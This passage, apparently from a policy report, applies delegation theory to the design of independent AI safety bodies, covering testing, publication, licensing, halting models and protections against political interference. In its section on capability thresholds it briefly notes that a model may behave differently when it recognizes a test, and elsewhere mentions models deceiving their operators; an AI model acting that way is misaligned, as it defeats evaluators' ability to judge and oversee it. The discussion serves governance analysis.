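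German telephone regulation moved along this scale in about a decade. Gehring describes how, until 1989, a single state authority supplied telephone services and supervised itself, with a chain of command from the minister to every postal worker. By 1998 Germany had a separate regulator, which applied rules written by parliament and the economics ministry. The ministry could still send the regulator general directives, but had to publish them in the official gazette. It could no longer make or alter decisions in particular cases. Gehring observes that once such an agency exists, it begins to bind the principal that created it.

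### An awkward test

If Majone is right, laws that delegate for credibility should restrict the delegate less than laws that delegate for efficiency. Franchino (2002), in *Efficiency or Credibility?*, examined this in 601 provisions of EU legislation. The study distinguished powers given to the European Commission for credibility from those given for efficiency, then compared these powers with the constraints the laws placed on them. Contrary to the theory, constraints were generally associated more with delegation for credibility than for efficiency.

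Provisions that made it easier for national governments and their officials to control the Commission did follow the expected pattern, and were more likely to accompany delegation for efficiency. Much of Majone's argument may therefore still hold, because it only requires provisions of this kind to be rare where credibility matters. A law that lets a committee of ministry officials veto a safety body's decisions would be one example. Requiring the body to give reasons for each decision, or to decide within sixty days, would restrict it without giving a minister any control over it. However, this explanation came after the fact, and a correlation between powers and constraints cannot show what the legislators intended.

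Gilardi found better support for Majone in a 2002 study, which scored the independence of 33 regulators and concluded that the need for credibility explained much of the variation. Regulators of economic activity tended to be more independent, though the effect depended on each country's veto players. The two studies are compatible because Gilardi scored how independent regulators were, while Franchino counted legal constraints of every kind. A long list of duties in a draft AI law therefore doesn't mean the new body will be weak, since what matters is who can use those duties against it.

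### Delegates with a reputation of their own

Alter, who studies international courts, thinks trustees differ from agents in more than how much discretion they have. In her definition, principals select a trustee for its personal or professional reputation, let it decide by its own best judgment or professional standards, and have it act on behalf of a beneficiary. An ordinary agent has only the authority its principal gives it, whereas a trustee already has some of its own because people respect its expertise, fairness or moral standing. If a government asked a widely trusted epidemiologist to run an AI safety body, many people would believe the epidemiologist over the minister, and dismissing the epidemiologist would hurt the minister politically even if the law allowed it.

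An agent misbehaves by departing from its principal's wishes. Alter, drawing on work by Robert Keohane and Ruth Grant, reports that a trustee can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within the office's powers and served its purpose.

Alter also expects threats to work badly on trustees. The principal is often a group whose members have to agree before they can punish anyone. Professionals may accept punishment rather than make a decision that would ruin their reputation, and the beneficiary may side with them. Politicians who dislike a trustee's decisions will therefore mostly try to persuade it, criticize its reasoning in public or send the next dispute elsewhere. On this view, a minister facing a damaging AI report would argue that the testers had used unrealistic prompts, or ask a different office to test the next model.

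Her evidence comes from cases in which a court ruled against the United States on matters the country cared about. In one, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which hears appeals in trade disputes, required the US to show that a damaging change in lamb imports had been unforeseen. American politicians said the court had invented this obligation, but the US removed its trade protection nine months early, at a cost of $42.7 million. In another, Nicaragua sued the US in 1984 at the International Court of Justice for supporting a rebel movement. The US boycotted part of the case and withdrew from the court's general compulsory jurisdiction, but the court ruled against it and later accepted a case against it from Iran. Governments did not replace the judges, cut the court's budget or rewrite its mandate in either dispute.

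Pollack (2007), in *Principal-Agent Analysis and International Delegation*, replied that the division between agents and trustees "needlessly dichotomizes a continuum of agent discretion". He argued that principals have many motives and grant many degrees of freedom, so a trustee is an agent with a lot of discretion, and very few real bodies would meet a strict definition of a trustee. His opponents concede some of this. Majone wrote that "a trustee is an agent and something more", and Alter places the two at opposite ends of a continuum, along which an agent can move by building a reputation. The two sides still disagree about whether reputation gives a body any freedom that its legal protections do not explain.

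The best evidence would come from comparing two bodies with the same legal protections, the same budget rules and equally visible work, one led by a party loyalist and the other by someone with independent standing. If formal controls fully explain how such bodies act, the two should act alike, but Alter predicts that they would not. A change of government offers another test, since Thatcher and Stone Sweet expect a trustee's decisions to shift less than an agent's when the principals want something new. The year before a reappointment offers a third, because that is when an agent has most reason to please its principals.

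A body that nobody has punished may be either respected or obedient, so observation alone proves little. Alter complains that scholars have used the principal-agent model to explain opposite findings about the European Court of Justice. Some thought the court was timid because its judges serve short terms, while others thought it was bold because states need unanimity to change its rules. The few statistical studies she knew of did not show that fear of punishment influenced international judges, though Erik Voeten found modest support for the idea that shorter terms made them less activist.

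Elsig and Pollack (2012), in *Agents, trustees, and international courts*, later tested principal-agent predictions on appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. In a passage reproduced in IELP Blog's *The Politicization of the Appellate Body Nomination Process* (2011), they call the selection "deeply politicized" and describe governments screening candidates for their views on specific issues. This makes it harder to believe that states choose judges for reputation alone, though it does not refute Alter, who accepted that states can exert control when they appoint judges.

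In 2008 Alter thought states would not take the most drastic option, destroying a court or removing its powers, because they still found courts useful. Zaccaria (2022), in *You're Fired!*, used 22 interviews with officials and experts to trace how the Trump administration vetoed every appointment and reappointment to the Appellate Body until it could no longer function. The court's impressive reputation did not protect it, which counts against Alter's theory. But the US disabled the court instead of bringing it into line, which fits her claim that threats do not easily change how trustees decide. If the respected and stubborn director of an AI safety body refused to hold back a report, the government could likewise leave the post empty when the director's term ended.

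### Tucker's ladder

In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, ranks public bodies by their distance from day-to-day politics, which does not require settling this dispute. His ladder runs from simple agents through trustees to guardians. Executive agencies such as the US Environmental Protection Agency, over which the president has daily influence, are near the bottom. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, is only semi-independent because Congress decides its budget every year. A fully independent agency, such as the Federal Reserve, controls its own policy tools, gives its policymakers secure jobs and has some freedom over its budget.

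Even a trustee of this kind has a superior. Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, insists that an independent central bank is not a fourth branch of government, because it exists at the legislature's pleasure. The bank answers to legislators for how well it carries out its task, and the legislators answer to voters for setting the task and letting the arrangement continue. A guardian, by contrast, is best understood as a body that an ordinary majority cannot overrule or abolish, such as a constitutional court. Tucker treats the European Central Bank as an exception among central banks because no assembly can take back or rewrite its mandate in the usual way. The word "guardian" has an old and rather undemocratic history. OMFIF's *Delegating power to the governors* (2018) notes that Tucker's book goes back to Plato's guardians, an elite caste.

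Nobody can give a trustee orders, so it needs another reason to do its job. Tucker, drawing on the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, argues that this reason is esteem. Politicians want to be re-elected, so they favour what is popular today. An unelected expert may care more about the respect of colleagues and the public, and can earn it by doing what the law requires. This works only if people can see whether the expert has done so. They could check whether a safety body had published the results of agreed tests within sixty days, but could hardly check whether it had "made AI safe". Tucker's tests for when to delegate at all rest partly on this point.

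The AI testing offices in Britain and the United States are simple agents. Their governments can redirect them at any time, however respected their staff are. A testing office could become a trustee in one narrow respect if a law gave it the final decision on publishing its results. It would not need power over developers for this, and the minister could still decide which risks it studied first.

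A licensing authority fits partly in the trustee category. Elected politicians could set the general conditions for a licence, and the authority would decide which models met them, as in the German division between ministry and regulator. If the legislature renewed the authority's budget every year, the authority would be semi-independent at best, because an unpopular refusal might lead to a budget cut the next year.

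Developers will believe a body's threat to halt their models only if that body is a trustee. The European Commission already has the power to halt models but is less of a trustee than its reputation suggests. Thatcher and Stone Sweet regard the Commission as a trustee when it enforces the competition rules in the EU treaties, and more as an agent when it applies ordinary EU legislation. The AI Act is ordinary legislation, so the governments and parliamentarians who passed it can amend it. Majone (2000) worried that the Commission had become too political to make credible commitments, and proposed giving more power to independent European agencies.

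Going further than a trustee and creating a guardian would be hard to justify while the evidence on AI risk is so uncertain, though the stakes of halting a model might lead a state to consider it. If a trustee blocks a safe and useful medical model by mistake, the legislature can change the law within months, whereas it might need a constitutional amendment if a guardian made the same mistake.

Delegation also differs in whose freedom it limits. In a separate article on courts, Alter (2008) distinguishes delegation that binds other people from delegation that binds the delegating state itself, and argues that only the second inherently compromises sovereignty. Licensing mostly binds companies, so politicians give up relatively little. An order to halt a model can bind both companies and the state, because ministries and armed forces may be using the same model. Governments will probably resist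 independence most strongly where the order would apply to their own systems.

### Four parties in the AI case

"Principal" and "beneficiary" are easy to confuse when applied to AI, because at least four parties have a stake in what a safety body does. Alter criticizes principal-agent studies for shifting between the public, the government and the parliament as the principal, which changes whom the agent should obey.

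The legislature is the principal. It grants the body its authority, appoints the head or decides who will, and can rewrite the mandate. The current public elects the legislature, so in democratic theory the legislature's authority comes from the public. Members of the public are also beneficiaries, since an attack on a hospital network would hurt them. But they do not instruct the body, and an opinion poll against one of its decisions does not change its legal duty.

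Future people can only be beneficiaries, because they cannot appoint anyone, complain or vote. The trustee model does not settle whether a body may legitimately put their interests ahead of living voters' wishes. Future people also cannot give a trustee the esteem that Tucker relies on, which has to come from people alive now, above all other experts. Many experts on advanced AI work for developers or may do so later, so a safety official who wants their respect could end up seeking the industry's approval.

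Developers are neither the body's principals nor, as regulated companies, its intended beneficiaries. The body owes them fair procedures and consistent decisions, but not loyalty. Still, the state's promise will change how developers build models only if they believe it. In telecommunications, a credible regulator reassures private investors that the rules will stay stable, so their confidence is a sign of success. An AI safety body has to convince developers that it will act against them if they skip their safety work. Developers who say they are comfortable with the body may trust it to be fair, or they may expect it to back down.

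## Which AI safety decisions suit a trustee?

A government can make an AI safety body a trustee for some decisions and keep it as an agent for others. Economists and political scientists have proposed several tests for deciding which role suits a decision. They did not design these tests for AI, but the tests apply fairly well, except when someone has to check whether the body is doing its job.

### Tucker's conditions

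Tucker would insulate a body from politicians only after wide public debate, and only if several conditions all hold. Legislators must be able to specify the goal, the public's preferences about it must be reasonably settled, and politicians must have trouble committing to the policy themselves. The body must not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's values. The full list from his book, reprinted in Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, also requires policy tools that people confidently expect to work, outside experts in the field, and a legislature able to oversee the body. Tucker doesn't consider a need for expertise enough by itself, because experts can give public advice while politicians decide.

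Many existing bodies fail the condition about goals. US law tells the Environmental Protection Agency to limit air pollutants with an "adequate margin of safety", which leaves the agency to decide how much is adequate. A mandate for "AI safety" would be even vaguer. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, counts at least four meanings of the phrase: making AI systems pursue the intended goals, testing them for dangerous capabilities, making them reliable in use, and designing institutions to govern them. A director could spend the whole budget on any one of these and claim to be fulfilling the mandate. Tucker wants specific objectives partly because politicians can otherwise change policy by changing the people in charge.

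Tucker contrasts financial stability, where public preferences are settled, with environmental policy, where they are not. Hardly anyone wants banks to collapse, but people disagree about how much they would give up for cleaner air. AI policy includes both kinds of question. Most people would oppose letting someone use an AI model to help attack a hospital, but they disagree about how long to delay useful products to prevent such attacks.

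The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is Tucker's example of a state delegating too much in a field where people still disagree. The bureau largely sets its own budget and gets its money through the central bank, so Congress has little financial control over it. Yet after the 2016 election the president's budget director became its acting head, and Money and Banking reports sharp political changes there.

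### Careers and elections

*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) compares an elected politician with an appointed official, both of whom need a reason to work hard. In its model, the result of a policy is y = θ + a + ε, where θ is the policymaker's ability, a is effort, and ε is luck. The policymaker dislikes effort and chooses how much to make before learning θ. Other people see only y, so they cannot tell whether a good result came from ability, effort or luck.

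The official wants a reputation for ability, either because it may lead to a better job or as a source of pride. The reward is therefore other people's estimate of the official's ability, θ, after they see the result, y. The politician wants to be re-elected, and succeeds if y is at least as good as voters would expect from an average replacement. Every improvement in y helps the official's reputation, but the politician gains nothing extra from beating the voters' threshold by a wide margin.

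Let σ_θ and σ_ε be the standard deviations of ability and luck. If a good reputation and re-election are each worth 1, the official works until the added burden per unit of extra effort equals σ_θ²/(σ_θ² + σ_ε²), the share of the variance in results that comes from ability. The politician works until it equals 1/√(2π(σ_θ² + σ_ε²)), the increase in the chance of re-election per unit of extra effort. The table assumes that effort a imposes a burden of a²/2 and shows what each would do in four invented cases.

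| Variation in ability (σ_θ) | Variation in luck (σ_ε) | Official's effort | Politician's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The official works harder than the politician at jobs where ability varies widely, because good results in those jobs are better evidence of talent. Testing an advanced AI model for dangerous capabilities is probably such a job. The politician works harder at jobs that most people could do about equally well.

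The last row is less encouraging for AI safety. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that poor monitoring reduces the effort of both the official and the politician and is not a reason to prefer either. But their formulas imply that the official's effort falls faster as luck becomes more important. In the table, the official goes from well ahead of the politician to slightly behind. Alesina and Tabellini add that professional peers judge officials, while ordinary voters judge politicians. If peers can discount luck well enough to face a σ_ε of 1 while voters face 3, the official's effort is 0.50 and the politician's is 0.13. An AI safety official's advantage may therefore depend on whether outside experts can examine the work.

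Alesina and Tabellini's model conflicts with Tucker's view on one point. They find that voters might want an official, rather than a politician, to divide up benefits, because a politician can win by rewarding a majority and giving everyone else nothing. They cite India, where a nonpolitical commission that shares out revenue among the states has followed the stated aims of fairness more closely than a commission of politicians. However, India's commission uses criteria set in advance, such as relative poverty. There is no accepted formula for weighing a patient's need for a new AI-designed drug against the danger that the AI model behind it might pose to someone else.

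A second paper, *Bureaucrats or politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2008), extends the comparison to several tasks. Politicians do better when society's preferences are uncertain and flexibility is valuable, or when losers need compensation. Officials do better when short-sightedness or time inconsistency is a problem, or when vested interests have a lot at stake. All of these conditions occur somewhere in AI policy, so the better choice varies from one decision to another.

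### Why a narrow mission helps

An official who works for a reputation needs other people to know what to judge them on. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, found that officials have weaker incentives when their agency pursues several missions, and weaker still when outsiders are unsure which missions it is really pursuing.

To see why, suppose the official in the second row of the table has two tasks that depend on the same ability. Luck affects each one separately, and outsiders judge the official by the average result. Extra work on one task raises the average by only half as much as it would raise a single result. Outsiders give the average more weight because it is a better guide to ability, but less than twice as much, so the official's total effort falls from 0.50 to 0.33. With three tasks, it falls to 0.25.

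Uncertainty about a safety body's mission makes its results harder to interpret. If the body publishes an excellent study of cyberattacks and a poor one of biological weapons, outsiders may not know whether its biologists are weak or its director chose to concentrate on cyberattacks. The poor study then does less damage to the director's reputation than it should. A mandate that names both dangers and ranks them would make it harder for the director to excuse the poor study as a choice of focus. Dewatripont and colleagues also found that specialization strengthens officials' incentives, and that a shared profession gives an agency a sense of mission.

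Conflicting missions also cause problems inside an agency. Carrigan reports in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* that staff who manage conflicting relationships are generally less certain how their work serves their agency's goals, and that their agencies are less likely to achieve those goals. A unit that has to both test developers' models and promote the national AI industry could easily have these problems. But Carrigan warns that putting some goals first or separating the missions can lead to neglect or poor coordination. For example, testers whose mandate covers only cyberattacks and biological weapons have little reason to check whether a model deceives its operators. Legislators who choose a narrow mission therefore have to revisit the list of dangers as AI changes.

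### Five decisions

The verdicts below combine Tucker's conditions with the results on careers and narrow missions.

| Decision | Clear, narrow goal? | Settled preferences? | Commitment problem? | Big choices about gains and losses? | Career motive helps? | Suits a trustee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring dangerous capabilities | Yes, for named dangers | Mostly | Weak | No | Yes | Methods only |
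| Publishing results | Yes | Mostly | Strong | Seldom | Yes | Yes |
| Setting the acceptable level of risk | No | No | Moderate | Yes | No | No |
| Licensing a developer | If the law sets criteria | Partly | Strong | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, under those criteria |
| Halting a model | If the law sets a limit | Partly | Strong | Mostly after release | Yes, before release | Mainly before release |

Measuring capabilities takes scarce skill, and other experts can check a test by repeating it. But a minister who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon gains little from a false answer, at least while the result stays private. The government can therefore direct this work much as it directs other research, except for the choice of method. A minister who expects the result to become public might prefer an easier test, so the testers should decide how to test even if the minister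 decides which danger to test for first.

The case for a trustee is strongest for publishing results, because missed deadlines are easy to see and ministers may want to hide results that hurt a local company. A body that publishes every result under the same rule does not have to choose which companies to hurt. Omissions for security reasons are harder to check, because outsiders cannot see what was left out.

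Setting the acceptable level of risk meets almost none of Tucker's conditions for delegation. A stricter level might delay a medical tool for everyone to protect a smaller number of people from an attack, and voters have not settled how to make that trade-off. Politicians may well be tempted to relax the level later, but this commitment problem alone cannot justify delegation, because all of Tucker's conditions have to hold.

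A licensing authority would face heavy lobbying from applicants, and Alesina and Tabellini expect officials to resist vested interests better than politicians do. The legislature should still decide who needs a licence, since that rule can determine whether small companies can compete. The rule is hard to write. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against general thresholds based on the size or type of developer, which could include large companies that are only trying out AI. It also advises against relying on training compute alone, which is the amount of computation used to build a model.

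Halting a model suits a trustee better before release than after people have started using it. Before release, a halt mainly hurts the developer and its investors, and the government is most tempted to give in. After release, someone would also have to decide which of the hospitals that relied on the model get help first, and politicians should make that decision. Tucker also says that independent agencies should not impose ruinous fines, and withdrawing a small developer's only model could ruin the developer too. But he accepts political overrides if the law explicitly provides for them and politicians use them openly. A safety body could therefore order an urgent halt to a model already in use, and ministers could publicly reverse the order.

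### Judging a body when nothing has happened

Licensing and halting both require a judgment about danger, and the legislature must be able to tell whether the trustee is judging well. This is difficult because AI safety officials have no agreed measure comparable to a central bank's price index, and their greatest success might be preventing an attack, which is hard to observe.

Even a numerical target would not solve this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Suppose a legislature similarly set a limit of one AI catastrophe per 10,000 model-years, and 50 advanced models were in use. A body that held the risk exactly at the limit would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe in ten years, and a careless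 body that allowed ten times the risk would still have a 61 percent chance. To be 95 percent confident from experience alone that the risk was within the limit, the country would need about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe, which would take 600 years with 50 models.

Nuclear engineers assess the risk of rare accidents by combining estimates of how often each component fails. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts to ask whether something similar could work for AI. They point out that the nuclear method assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, which nobody can yet do for a general-purpose AI model. A model of AI catastrophe also couldn't be fully checked unless the catastrophe happened, whereas insurers can check a flood model against flood records.

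The nearest parallel is probably bank regulation aimed at financial stability. Money and Banking observes that US law gives the Federal Reserve no numerical goal for stability, that much of the evidence is confidential company information, and that regulators negotiate privately with their foreign counterparts. All three problems are likely to arise in AI. Tucker calls bank supervision of this kind a "trust us" regime, because legislators cannot judge it until a bank has failed. He objects to this secrecy even though he thinks financial stability needs independent regulators.

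Capability thresholds are the most common substitute for a direct measure of risk. A threshold is a level of performance that triggers a response, such as extra security when a model can guide a novice through most steps of an attack. Testers can check for that level before anyone gets hurt. But risk also depends on who wants to attack and how well the targets defend themselves. A model can therefore cross a threshold without causing much harm, or stay below it and still be dangerous when combined with other tools.

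Developers can game a threshold by training a model on material that resembles the test, or by testing it in a way that hides what it can do. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Developers can also game a threshold by counting only "marginal risk", the extra danger over a baseline, because they choose different baselines. Suppose a novice has a 5 percent chance of carrying out an attack without AI, and each of ten successive models adds two percentage points. Every developer can truthfully call its addition small, although the ten models together have raised the chance to 25 percent.

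Whoever sets a threshold can also change it. Wallsten recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its categorical promise not to train models above certain capability thresholds without proven safeguards, and cited competition as a reason. A company would find it harder to change a legal threshold, but a government worried about foreign competitors could also drop one by amending the law.

Incident counts measure real harm. They work best for frequent, visible problems such as fraud, and worst for rare disasters. Jackson and colleagues note that the usual public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part, and that companies have reasons to report their successes and not their failures. If legislators reward a safety body for low numbers, its officials can also manipulate the count by defining "incident" narrowly or making reports tedious to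 file. A body that improves its reporting system, meanwhile, will appear to have made AI more dangerous. Incident counts are therefore useful for finding out what is going wrong, but a poor way to decide whether a director deserves another term.

Legislators could instead examine the quality of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can address unusual dangers that standard tests miss. But the developer usually writes it and can leave out an awkward hazard, and outsiders may find its claims hard to verify. Scoring the documents helps only partly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' general safety policies, giving one of them 9 percent for putting its risk tolerance into measurable terms. Such scores make policies easier to compare, but a company could raise its score by adding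 paragraphs without changing how it builds models.

Each substitute can mislead by itself, but manipulating all three at once is harder. A developer that has trained its model to pass a capability test may still have trouble explaining a series of reported attacks. Legislators could also judge the body by its predictions. Researchers already run uplift studies, which measure how much better novices perform a dangerous task with access to a model. If the body published its forecast before each study, outside experts could see how often it was wrong and whether it usually erred towards caution or leniency. A conscientious director could build a reputation on good forecasts, though they would not prove that the body's estimates of catastrophe were right.

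### Who chooses the level of risk

Some people would conclude that politicians should make all judgments about AI risk. On this view, the acceptable level of risk is a political choice about whose safety counts and what people should give up for it, which no test can settle. Tucker himself argues that when a legislature hands an unsettled question to an independent agency, it only moves the disagreement elsewhere and damages the legitimacy of better-justified delegations. Letting companies decide is hardly more democratic. The review of developers' safety policies scored one company zero on consulting the public or regulators about what risks were acceptable.

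The usual reply is to divide the decision. In Britain, as Alesina and Tabellini describe, politicians choose the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate that should achieve it. Tucker proposes a similar division for financial stability, with politicians setting or approving the level of resilience and an independent body pursuing it. For AI, a legislature would set the highest acceptable chance of a catastrophe, and a trustee would judge whether each model stayed within that limit. If ministers found the result too strict, they would have to ask for a different limit instead of a favour for one company.

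This division is right in principle, but it is harder to maintain for AI than for inflation. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the trustee's experts estimate a model's risk at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The model passes if the trustee uses the lowest estimate and fails if it uses the highest. Jackson and colleagues warn that small changes in assumptions can shift estimates a great deal, and suggest that enforcing a limit may require cautious, upper-end figures. How much caution to use is partly a question of values, so the legislature should also answer it in the law.

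Legislators have so far avoided being this specific. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the severity of the event (more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but leaves developers to define and assess their own thresholds. A vague limit lets politicians claim to have acted on safety without saying how much risk they would accept. If they later hand enforcement to a trustee without specifying this, the trustee will have to choose the level of risk.

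## Which devices protect a body from political pressure?

A legislature that has decided how much AI risk to accept must still protect the officials who apply its limit. It can choose from nine main devices, most of which central banks have long used. Each makes one kind of interference harder, but politicians know a way around each.

### The statute and the people at the top

A body founded by statute keeps its powers until parliament changes the law, so a minister cannot abolish it alone. But parliament can change the law even for a famously independent body such as Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. According to *Comment on Susanne Lohmann*, the country's constitutional court had said that the lower house could amend the bank's law without the upper house's consent. AI laws can also change quickly. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026),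 in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, note that a 2026 regulation has already revised the timetable for several of the Act's duties on high-risk systems.

When several actors must agree on an appointment, no single politician can install a loyalist. At the Bank of Canada, for example, the board of directors appoints the governor with the cabinet's approval (Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl, 2025, *Don't Take It for Granted*). Politicians usually get around this by leaving the post vacant. CAISSI's last permanent director resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press, and the head of its parent institute now runs it as well. Requiring more people to agree makes vacancies more likely, because any of them can hold up the choice. A law can reduce the problem by keeping the outgoing director in post until a successor arrives, or by letting the board name an acting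 director.

Long staggered terms stop a new government from replacing everyone at once. Members of the Federal Reserve's board, for example, serve staggered 14-year terms (Caputo, 2024, *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*). With seven seats and one vacancy every two years, a president can normally fill only two in a four-year term. A president can fill more if members leave early, and AI experts can usually leave for much higher pay at a developer.

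Overlapping terms may also change how members vote. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, modelled a central bank run by two people whose terms overlap. Some members always vote for zero inflation, while others are tempted to boost the economy with surprise inflation, and the public cannot tell them apart. A newly appointed member of the second type often votes strictly to build a tough reputation, but votes for inflation when a large shock makes it valuable. The committee is therefore fairly strict in normal times and flexible in a crisis. A lenient member of an AI licensing panel might likewise vote strictly at first, because developers who expect refusals do more safety work and bring the panel fewer dangerous models. This requires public votes, and in the model the incentive disappears in a member's final period, when there is no reputation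 left to protect.

Removal protection means that an official can be dismissed only for stated causes, though the US constitution may limit how far Congress can grant it. Canada's central bank governor holds office during "good behaviour", but in 1961 the government tried to remove the governor, James Coyne, by introducing a bill that declared his post vacant. Coyne had criticized the government in speeches, and it thought his policy too restrictive. The House of Commons passed the bill and the Senate rejected it, but Coyne then resigned anyway.

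### Money and staff

A body with its own income does not have to please whoever writes the annual budget. The Federal Reserve funds itself with interest from government securities, and the Bank of Canada says its financial assets let it operate without relying on government appropriations. Such income can fall short. From early 2023 the Bank of Canada paid more interest than it earned, and by late 2025 its liabilities exceeded its assets by about 9 billion Canadian dollars. Parliament passed a special provision letting the bank keep future profits until it had made up its losses. Kronick and colleagues want a permanent rule, because a government could use such losses to press the bank for particular policies.

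An AI safety body has no income from bonds. The nearest equivalent would be a fee that developers must pay by law. If the fee depended on the number of models approved, the body would lose money whenever it refused one, so charging by the size of the developer would be safer.

Control of hiring and pay lets a body choose its own experts and offer enough to keep them. At the Bank of Canada, a board with up to 12 independent directors oversees staffing. A government can get around this control by transferring staff. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to two presidential advisers. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which may well be true. But such a transfer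 can remove a testing unit's leaders without dismissing anyone, unless the law requires the body's consent.

### Decisions, publication and access

Some bodies make decisions that no minister can reverse. The German telephone regulator of 1998 could decide particular cases, and the ministry could not change the result. A minister can still change the general rules so that the next case comes out differently. For example, a minister who cannot reverse a licence refusal might redefine which AI models need a licence.

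A duty to publish stops ministers from blocking a report, which is the easiest way to interfere, but it covers only what the law specifies. Canadian law requires the Bank of Canada to produce an annual report and audited accounts. The bank's quarterly report on the economic outlook is voluntary, although it is far more useful for judging interest rates. An AI law could similarly require an annual report from a testing body but leave the publication of damaging test results optional. Ministers can also delay a report or declare parts of it secret, so the law needs a deadline and a rule on what can be left out.

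One such rule already exists in a private agreement. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether the findings depended significantly on them. A government body could have the same right against its own ministers, so that readers would know when information had been withheld and roughly how much it mattered.

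Of these devices, AI bodies most often lack guaranteed access to models. Bank examiners have a legal right to demand a bank's records, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that outside AI evaluators work at the companies' discretion. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and the company says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, which it could presumably withdraw. Even if evaluators had a legal right to access, a developer could hand over a weaker version of the model or deliver it a day before release, so the law would have to specify the version, the date and a penalty.

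### Gilardi's index of formal independence

Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, combined many of these devices into a numerical index. The index has five dimensions: the status of the agency's head, the status of its management board, its relations with government and parliament, its control of money and organization, and its regulatory powers. These dimensions contain 21 indicators in total, each scored from 0 to 1. For instance, a term of six to eight years scores 0.80, and a four-year term scores 0.40. Each dimension's score is the average of its indicators, and the overall score is the average of the five dimensions.

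The table applies the index to an invented AI safety body under two possible statutes.

| Dimension | Weak statute | Score | Strong statute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | One minister appoints the head for four years, can renew the term repeatedly and can dismiss at will | 0.07 | Cabinet and parliament jointly appoint an independent person for a single seven-year term; dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy; no other government post | 0.87 |
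| Board | Same as for the head | 0.07 | Same as for the head | 0.87 |
| Government and parliament | No statement of independence; the minister approves the annual report and can overturn any decision; parliament only receives the report | 0.25 | Stated independence; both only receive the annual report; government can overturn decisions under set conditions | 0.67 |
| Money and organization | Government provides and controls the budget and decides on staff; both decide on internal structure | 0.13 | Fees and a grant provide the budget; public auditors check it; the body decides on staff and structure | 0.79 |
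| Regulatory powers | Shared with the government | 0.25 | The body alone | 1.00 |
| Overall | | 0.15 | | 0.84 |

Under the strong statute, the head scores 0.80 for length of term, 0.75 for joint appointment, 0.67 for limits on dismissal, and 1 each for the single term, the ban on other posts and the required independence. The six indicators average 0.87.

Gilardi scored 33 regulators of electricity, telecommunications, financial markets, food safety and medicines in seven European countries. The highest score was 0.75, for the Belgian and Italian electricity regulators, so the strong statute would score higher than any regulator in his data. The lowest score for a separate agency was 0.21, for Germany's medicines institute. He gave a score of zero to any ministry that regulated directly.

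Gilardi's finding that economic regulators tend to be more independent came from his second test of Majone's theory. In the first, regulators of recently opened markets scored higher for independence and those in countries with many veto players scored lower, while a country's exposure to the world economy made no difference. But veto players did not reduce the effect of market opening, which Gilardi wrote cast serious doubt on the theory. He then compared economic with social regulation, and that version passed the equivalent test and accounted for nearly half of the variation in scores. The finding is less secure because he chose the better-fitting category after seeing the first results and had only 33 cases. If it holds, AI safety bodies may tend to have less independence, because their work resembles regulating food and medicines more than regulating electricity. Still, Britain's medicines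 agency scored 0.70, well above its financial regulator.

The index works better as a checklist than as a measure of safety from interference. If the strong statute let the people who appoint the head also dismiss the head at will, the score would fall only from 0.84 to 0.82, although that change might undo much of the statute's other protections. Gilardi admits that any weighting of the parts is arbitrary. The index also counts regulatory powers as independence, so a body that only tested models and gave advice could score no more than 0.64 under an otherwise identical statute. No indicator covers a duty to publish test results or a right of access to models, so a legislature could add both without raising the score.

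### Overruling a body in the open

Governments sometimes have good reason to overrule an independent body. The economist Susanne Lohmann proposed in 1992, as Mihov and Sibert explain, that a government should appoint a central banker stricter than itself but keep the power to override that person and incur a penalty for doing so. The penalty deters the government in normal times but not in a severe crisis, so in a crisis the banker gives way enough to avoid being overruled.

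In the earlier example, a strict delegate who counts every harm double blocks the unsafe model. Suppose the government would lose 30 in votes and public embarrassment if it overrode that decision. It would gain only 20 from the release, so it lets the decision stand. The developer then does its safety work, and society gets 40.

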